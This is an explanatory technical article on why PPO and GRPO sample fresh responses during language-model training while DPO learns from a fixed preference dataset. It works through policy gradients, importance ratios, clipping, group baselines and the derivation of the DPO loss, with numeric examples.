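# Why PPO and GRPO generate new responses during training while DPO uses a fixed preference dataset, and how the data goes stale

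## The shared objective and the meaning of on-policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are algorithms for adjusting a large language model after its initial training on text. Developers use them to make a model's answers more helpful, or more often correct on tasks such as mathematics and programming. PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm, dates from 2017. DPO appeared in 2023. GRPO, a variant of PPO, followed in 2024 and is now commonly used to train models that reason at length before they answer.

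In PPO and GRPO, the model generates new responses throughout training, and the scores those responses receive are used to update it. Standard DPO learns from a dataset of response pairs collected before training, without generating new ones. This difference is a little surprising, because DPO and PPO-based training from human feedback start from the same mathematical objective.

A model is first pre-trained on a vast body of text. It then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. PPO, GRPO and DPO usually start from the resulting SFT model.

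### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens produced so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

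Here θ stands for the model's parameters, T for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ for the tokens in order. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model produces that response 2% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the full response. So "the policy" means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is a response sampled from a model during training.

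*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama 3 as about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different responses of 100 tokens. Nobody can compute an average over all of them, so in practice researchers estimate an average over a policy's responses by sampling some and averaging those.

### Where the reward comes from

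Training needs a measure of how good a response is. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so this measure is usually built from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to collect them, in which the SFT model generates two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Another language model can do the labelling instead.

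A pair gives an ordering but no score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that each response has some hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. One way to derive this formula, given by Zeng and colleagues, is to assume that the labeller perceives each reward with a random error from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, then picks the response whose reward looks higher. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation relies on that.

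People's preferences do not always fit the Bradley–Terry assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses two failures. Preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Labellers also have different tastes, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify which groups of labellers a dataset mixes together. DPO has both problems too, since its standard form makes the same assumption.

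Developers can use this formula to train a reward model, a network that scores any response. It often starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, so the loss falls as the network scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no human has seen. PPO-based training from human feedback depends on this because labellers could not keep up with the number of rollouts.

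For tasks with an answer key, the reward model can be replaced by a verifier, a program that checks responses automatically, for instance by running code against tests. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) used a mathematics verifier that recognises 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026) used three reward levels, giving 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format, and 0 for an answer the verifier could not parse.

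The source of reward and the training algorithm are separate choices. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with both DPO and GRPO, using verifiers for some tasks and a reward model for others. To build DPO pairs from verifier results, they chose one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem, and skipped any problem where the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. For open-ended requests, they scored several responses with the reward model and paired the highest with the lowest.

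### The objective and its average

A policy that chased reward alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, because a reward model is only accurate on responses resembling those it learned from. The standard remedy is a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model, usually the starting checkpoint, that the trained policy must stay close to. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

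with $\mathcal{D}$ the set of prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty of weight β on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses from the trained policy.

To see how β works, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Keeping the reference policy scores 0.5. A policy that gives the good answer 99% of the time has an expected reward of 0.99 and a KL divergence of about 0.64. With β = 0.1, it scores about 0.93, which is better than the reference policy. With β = 1, its score drops to about 0.35, which is worse.

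Rafailov and colleagues start from this same objective to derive DPO. GRPO's original form also includes the KL penalty, but Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many projects switch it off when they train reasoning models on verifiable rewards, which leaves only the expected reward in the objective.

The part of the formula that matters most for the choice of data is the subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$. For one prompt, with the logarithm of the ratio split into a difference of two logarithms, the whole objective is a weighted sum over responses:

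$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big[\,r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The objective is a sum over possible responses, each weighted by its probability under the current policy. Training changes these probabilities, so each update gives some responses more weight and others less. Samples from an earlier version of the model, or from a different model, estimate a sum with different weights. PPO and GRPO deal with this by sampling new responses from the updated policy. DPO instead uses a formula for the policy that maximises the objective, which turns training into classifying which response in a pair is preferred.

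### Whose responses, and when

The behaviour policy, written μ, is whatever produced the responses that a model trains on. It may be the model itself, an earlier version of it, another company's model, human writers, or a mixture. Training is on-policy when μ is the current policy and off-policy otherwise. The terms online and offline describe when the data is collected. Online training generates new responses as it goes, while offline training fixes all its data before it starts.

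The literature often treats online versus offline and on-policy versus off-policy as the same distinction. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, write of "online (on-policy) or offline (off-policy)" data. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines both pairs of terms, but its definition of "online" already requires that the responses come from the current policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" more narrowly, for responses that the model generated before its own training, and "offline" for responses that came with the dataset.

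A fixed dataset can be on-policy for at most one update, because that update changes the policy. Offline training is therefore nearly always off-policy, which makes the two terms easy to confuse. But off-policy training can also be online. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes a method in which one process keeps generating responses while another trains on slightly older ones.

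The same response can also be on-policy at one point in training and off-policy later. Cheng and colleagues describe a rollout as on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy if training reuses it in a later round.

PPO is online, and its data is on-policy or close to it. It samples a batch of responses from the current policy, then often makes several updates on that batch before sampling again. Strictly, only the first of those updates is on-policy. GRPO is also online. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, most open-source implementations of GRPO sample new responses for every update, which keeps them fully on-policy.

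Standard DPO, by contrast, is offline and off-policy. It typically trains on a public dataset of responses from models other than the one being trained.

DPO causes the most confusion when its pairs are sampled from the starting model, because learning from the model's own responses sounds on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO this way, with the reference policy generating the pairs, but note that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets. The method is offline because all the data exists before training starts. Guo and colleagues also classify it as off-policy because, from the second update onward, the responses come from a model that no longer matches the policy.

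DPO is online when its pairs are regenerated during training. Whether it is also on-policy depends on the synchronisation interval S, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. With S = 1, every pair comes from the current policy. With S = 100, the pairs are up to 99 updates old. Standard DPO corresponds to an infinite S.

### Initial mismatch and staleness

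"Off-policy" covers two kinds of gap between the data and the policy. Initial mismatch exists before the first update, for example because another model wrote the responses. Staleness develops afterwards, because training updates the policy but not the data. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction between an initial and a gradual distribution shift.

The initial mismatch is easy to measure. Guo and colleagues compared summaries from GPT-2 Large, a small older model, with summaries from Google's PaLM 2 S, and found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to the PaLM summaries. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a larger check, using 2,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback and several starting models. The model's own response had a higher probability than the dataset's response in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. This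 is roughly what one should expect, since sampling favours responses to which the model assigns high probability. The figures show that the gap exists but don't measure how much harm it does.

Data from the starting model grows staler as training changes the policy. Suppose the starting model gives some type of bad answer 1% of the time, and training cuts this to 0.01%. About 1% of the responses in the dataset will still be that type, 100 times the current policy's rate. Meanwhile, another type of answer may have risen from 0.01% to 10%, but a dataset of a few hundred responses probably contains no example of it.

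The gaps also need different fixes. When the model behind a preference dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO begins, which brings the starting model closer to the data. Sampling the pairs from the starting model removes the initial mismatch entirely. Neither step addresses staleness, which has to be limited by generating new responses during training or keeping the policy from moving far.

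Stale data can also affect PPO through its reward model. PPO trains on new responses, but the reward model was usually trained on older preference pairs. As the policy changes, the reward model scores responses that are less and less like those it was trained on. Guo and colleagues conclude that feedback from a reward model cannot fully avoid distribution shift, however recent the responses are. A verifier that checks answers against a key doesn't have this problem because it isn't trained on preference data.

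The table lists each method's inputs, following the step-by-step protocols from Zeng and colleagues for PPO, GRPO and standard DPO. The value network in the first row is a second network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward.

| Method | What it takes in | Generates during training? | Are the responses on-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prompts, a reward model or verifier, a reference policy, a value network | Yes | Yes at the first update on each batch, slightly off-policy after that |
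| GRPO | Prompts, a reward model or verifier, often a reference policy | Yes, a group per prompt | Yes, if it samples afresh for every update |
| Standard DPO | A fixed set of preference pairs, a reference policy | No | No |
| DPO on the starting model's pairs | Preference pairs sampled from the starting model, a reference policy | No, only beforehand | Only at the first update |
| DPO with regenerated pairs | Prompts, a source of preference labels, a reference policy | Yes | Yes if S = 1, otherwise up to S − 1 updates old |

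## Why PPO and GRPO need new responses

PPO and GRPO improve a model by gradient ascent. They estimate how the expected reward would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly, then move all the parameters a small step in the direction that increases the expected reward. The estimate is an average over responses generated by the current model. Each step changes the model, so the next estimate needs new responses from the updated model.

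### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt x and leave the KL penalty out for now. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the parameters θ. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. Sampling cannot estimate this sum yet, because its terms are not weighted by probabilities. A rule from calculus fixes that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting this gives

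$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This gradient is an average over the policy's responses, so it can be estimated from samples. The model generates some responses, and the software averages $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ over them. The factor $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, known as the score, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response y more likely. The reward scales each response's contribution to the estimate. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, is the simplest form of this method.

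The formula suits language models because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so the gradient splits into one term per token. The formula doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from either a neural network or a verifier that returns 1 or 0. Adding the KL penalty back only replaces $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$.

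### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.8, and the current policy gives A a probability of 0.9. The policy computes these probabilities from one number per response, called a logit. Raising A's logit makes A more likely and B less likely, so training should raise it because A has the higher reward.

With respect to that logit, the score of A is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the score of B is −0.9. The true gradient weights each response by its current probability:

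$$0.9\times 1\times 0.1 \;+\; 0.1\times 0.8\times(-0.9) = 0.09 - 0.072 = +0.018$$

It is positive, so training should make A more likely, as one would hope.

Now suppose the samples came from an earlier version of the model, which produced A and B equally often. Averaging over those samples without any correction gives

$$0.5\times 1\times 0.1 \;+\; 0.5\times 0.8\times(-0.9) = 0.05 - 0.36 = -0.31$$

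This has the wrong sign, so the update would make the better response less likely, even though the rewards are all correct. The error arises because B appears in the old samples five times as often as the current policy would produce it, and since B's reward is also positive, every copy of B raises B's probability. Repeating the uncorrected update would lower A's probability from 0.9 to about 0.56, where the policy would match the old samples weighted by their rewards.

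A much smaller gap than the one between 0.5 and 0.9 can also flip the sign of the gradient estimate. If the samples come from a policy that gave A a probability of 0.9, and training has since raised it to 0.95, the true gradient is +0.0095 but the uncorrected estimate is −0.031.

Negative rewards cause a different problem. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers rewards of 1 and −1 with samples from a fixed behaviour policy. The uncorrected update keeps pushing the policy away from the bad responses in the data without limit, and the model eventually degenerates unless safeguards are added. On-policy sampling limits this push because a response that becomes less likely is also sampled less often.

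### Importance ratios

Multiplying each sample by an importance ratio corrects the estimate. The ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy μ. For any quantity f(y),

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

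In the example, A's ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate from the old samples becomes

$$0.5\times 1.8\times 1\times 0.1 \;+\; 0.5\times 0.2\times 0.8\times(-0.9) = +0.018$$

which is the true gradient again.

Old samples can still be used in principle. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the corrected estimate is right on average as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every response that the current policy can produce. But real batches are small, so an estimate from a single batch can be far off. Suppose the old policy gave a response a probability of 1% and the current policy gives it 90%. A batch of 64 old samples has a 53% chance of not containing that response, in which case it contributes nothing to the estimate. If the response does appear, each copy has a weight of 90. The average over many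 batches is correct, but training updates the policy using individual batches, most of which give estimates that are far off.

Long responses make this worse, because a response's ratio is the product of its token ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the response's ratio is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes this exponential growth and shrinkage, and that practical implementations typically use a separate ratio for each token instead. Token ratios stay much closer to 1, but they correct only for the change in a token's probability given the text before it, not for the change in the probability of that earlier text.

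In theory, there is another way to use older samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) looks for off-policy updates that leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. In the general class of updates it covers, this requires either ratios for whole responses, which have the length problem just described, or a KL penalty combined with a particular baseline. The mean reward of a group of responses can serve as that baseline. Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that any given batch of old samples will move the policy towards the best one.

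### Baselines

PPO and GRPO also subtract a baseline from the reward. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better than expected a response was. With on-policy samples, the baseline doesn't change the average gradient because the scores average to zero. In the example, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

The baseline reduces the noise in the estimate. Without it, a single sample gives an estimate of 0.1 if it is A and −0.72 if it is B. Subtracting the current policy's expected reward, 0.98, from each reward changes these estimates to 0.002 and 0.162. The average is 0.018 either way, but the spread is about a fifth as large with the baseline.

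With old samples, the scores no longer average to zero, and for the half-and-half samples they average −0.4. Lambert uses this to split an off-policy estimate into two parts. One is the mean reward times the mean score, here 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.36. It depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it pushes the same way whichever response is better. The other is the covariance between reward and score, here +0.05, which contains the information about which response to prefer. They add up to the −0.31 found above.

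Subtracting the old samples' mean reward of 0.9 removes the first part:

$$0.5\times 0.1\times 0.1 \;+\; 0.5\times(-0.1)\times(-0.9) = +0.05$$

The sign is now right, but the estimate is almost three times too large because the covariance is still computed from the old samples. With two responses, the covariance equals the difference in reward multiplied by both probabilities, which is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the old samples and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 for the current policy.

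With more than two responses, training on old samples can even push a response's logit in the wrong direction. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the current policy produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. Its expected reward is 0.94, so B is below average and should become less likely. But if the old policy produced all three equally often, its mean reward was 0.6. A baseline computed from the old samples therefore makes B look above average, and the update raises B's logit when the true gradient would lower it.

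### PPO's training loop

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to get more than one update from each batch of samples. Standard policy gradient methods made one update per batch and then collected new data. Taking several steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient was, in their words, "not well-justified", and they found that it often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their experiments were on simulated robots and Atari games, but the loop is much the same for language models:

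1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The software keeps a record of each token's probability under this version of the model, which becomes the behaviour policy μ for the batch.
2. A reward model or verifier scores each response.
3. The value network's predictions turn the scores into an advantage for each token.
4. The software makes several passes, or epochs, over the batch. It updates the policy with the clipped objective described below and trains the value network on the same responses.
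5. The software discards the batch, and the updated policy generates the next one.

This loop uses two older models that are easy to confuse. The behaviour policy changes with every batch, while the reference policy usually stays frozen and is used only for the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO for language models usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token, while the reward model's score is usually added only at the last token.

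PPO therefore relies on the value network to assign credit to individual tokens. The network predicts the final reward from each point in the response. Suppose a response has three tokens and a reward of 1, and the predictions just before each token are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The first token raised the prediction by 0.1, the second lowered it by 0.3, and the reward after the third was 0.7 above the last prediction. PPO usually combines these changes using generalized advantage estimation, which gives each token its own change plus a shrinking share of the later ones. If the share shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per token, the setting Schulman and colleagues used, and there is no other discounting or KL penalty, the advantages are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.70. The second token has a positive advantage even though it lowered the prediction, because its advantage includes most of the 0.7 gain after the third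 token.

The value network also needs recent data. Its predictions depend on how the policy would continue from each point, so they go out of date as the policy changes. For instance, if the model gets better at recovering from a bad opening, the old prediction for that opening is too low. PPO keeps the network current by training it on each new batch, but the advantages stay fixed while it updates the policy on that batch. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that in each iteration, PPO estimates the advantages and then starts its inner updates. By the last update on a batch, both the responses and their advantages come from a slightly earlier policy.

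### Clipping

The first update on a batch needs no correction, because the current policy and the behaviour policy are identical and every importance ratio is 1. The ratios move away from 1 with the second update. PPO uses one ratio per token,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token t, and it maximises the average over tokens of

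$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar\rho_t A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\bar\rho_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ clipped to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so a value outside the interval becomes the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. The table shows the four cases where the ratio is outside the interval, for advantages of 1 and −1.

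| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 (clipped) | No push: a good token is already much more likely |
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 (unclipped) | Push up: a good token has become less likely |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 (clipped) | No push: a bad token is already much less likely |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 (unclipped) | Push down: a bad token has become more likely |

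When the clipped term is the smaller one, small changes in the token's probability don't change the objective, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient. This happens only when the policy has already moved the probability far enough in the desired direction. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the unclipped term applies and training can still correct it. Such moves happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one also shifts the probabilities of others. Clipping without the minimum would prevent training from correcting these mistakes.

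Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond the interval, but one large step can still overshoot it, and updates for other tokens can push the ratio out. The limit is also relative to the token's old probability, so for a token whose probability is rising, clipping takes effect at 0.6 if it started at 0.5, but at 0.012 if it started at 0.01. Lambert notes that this can slow the learning of rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a chain of reasoning.

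Clipping also limits how much the model can learn from one batch. With each pass, more tokens reach the edge of the interval and stop contributing to the gradient. To raise the probability of a good token further, PPO has to generate new responses, which resets every ratio to 1.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million training timesteps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

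| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty in place of clipping, seven settings (three target values and four fixed weights) | 0.62 to 0.74 |

The negative score comes from one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, where training without clipping produced behaviour far worse than random. That version still used importance ratios, so the ratios alone were not enough to make repeated updates safe. These older results come from very small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they don't establish which value of ε suits a language model.

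### GRPO's training loop

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics without a value network. PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make the network accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the end of the response.

GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. For a group of G responses with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of response i is

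$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The rest of the loop follows PPO: generate, score, compute advantages, update with the clipped objective, and generate again. GRPO's original form puts the KL penalty directly into the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

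Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If two of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have gotten +1 and each wrong answer −1.

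Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight. For example, one correct answer among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9. Lambert describes a disagreement over this division. Some researchers drop it because it favours questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. But dropping it reduces the weight of hard questions with few correct answers, which may be among the most useful.

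The group's mean is a sensible baseline only if the group comes from a recent policy. Suppose an old policy solved a problem 25% of the time and the current one solves it 90% of the time. In a group that matches the old rate, a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. At the current rate, the advantages would be about +0.33 and −3. Training on the old group therefore rewards correct answers too much, now that they are routine, and penalizes wrong answers too little, now that they are unusual.

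If all the rewards in a group are equal, as when all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, each reward equals the group average, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and all the advantages come out as zero. Only the KL penalty still changes the policy, by pulling it towards the reference policy. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves that penalty out, and without it the group produces no gradient.

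Verifier rewards take only a few values, so all the responses in a group often get the same reward. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of four has a 12.5% chance of being all correct or all wrong. At a 90% success rate, the chance is about 66%. A problem can therefore provide useful comparisons early in training but hardly any later, and one that was too hard at first can become useful as the model improves. Training has to sample new responses to find out which problems are useful to the current policy.

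### How much reuse the two methods allow

In their main experiment, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and made a single update before generating new ones. GRPO in this form is an on-policy method. Every importance ratio was therefore 1 at the time of the update, and PPO's clipping had no effect. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

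PPO's robotics experiments reused data far more, making ten passes over each batch. For language models, Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Both PPO and GRPO sample on-policy but can tolerate a little reuse. Ratios correct part of the resulting mismatch, and clipping discourages it from growing. Reusing data for longer, or generating responses while training is under way, increases the mismatch that ratios and clipping have to handle.

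Even a single update per batch is not perfectly on-policy in practice. Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Lambert notes that the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters.

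## Why DPO can train without generating

Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, estimating the gradient at each step from the current policy's responses. DPO starts from a formula for the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues combined that formula with the Bradley–Terry model to derive a loss that needs only stored text, preference labels, and the probabilities that the policy being trained and a fixed reference model assign to the text.

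### The best policy as a formula

For one prompt x, the objective with the KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The bracket then becomes

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), fixes this:

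$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Written with π\*, the whole objective is

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

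In the earlier example, the good answer has reward 1, the bad one has reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, the good answer's weight is 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and the bad answer's is 0.5. They add up to Z ≈ 1.86, so π\* gives the good answer 73% of the time. Its score is log 1.86 ≈ 0.62, which is higher than the score of the reference policy (0.5) or the policy that gives the good answer 99% of the time (0.35). With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the good answer's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and π\* almost never gives the bad one.

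This formula was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### How the unknown constant cancels

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

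In the example with β = 1, the good answer's log-ratio is log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38, and adding log Z ≈ 0.62 gives its reward of 1. The bad answer's log-ratio is −0.62, and adding the same log Z gives its reward of 0.

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

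The two log-ratios in the example differ by 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, so a labeller prefers the good answer 73% of the time, as the original rewards imply. Z(x) cancels only when the data compares at least two responses to the same prompt, so it would remain if the data scored a single response. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the derivation to rankings of more than two responses.

Rewards can be written this way without losing generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, then any reward function equals β times the log-ratios of some policy, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant doesn't affect the preference probabilities or the best policy.

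### The loss, and where sampling disappears

Nobody knows π\*, so DPO puts the trained policy in its place and adjusts the parameters until the formula predicts the labels in the dataset. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

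where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a common software library for this kind of training, gives the same formula. It is the same classification loss that trains a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward network's output. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward.

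The original objective contained an average over responses from $\pi_\theta$. Solving for π\* algebraically removes that average, because the formula for π\* holds for each response separately. The DPO loss averages only over pairs in the dataset, and those pairs stay the same when θ changes. The software can therefore differentiate the loss directly, without the score trick or importance ratios from the previous section. The policy only has to compute the probability of existing responses, which a language model can do for any text, including text it didn't generate.

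Old pairs remain usable in DPO, as the earlier policy gradient example shows. Response A had a reward of 1 and B had 0.8, and uncorrected samples from an older model pushed the policy away from A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers prefer A to B 55% of the time. That rate depends only on the two rewards, so it doesn't change when the policy does. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one half, the DPO loss is lowest when A has a probability of 88%, the same as under π\*. Enough pairs labelled at the 55% rate lead to that policy regardless of which model wrote the responses or when.

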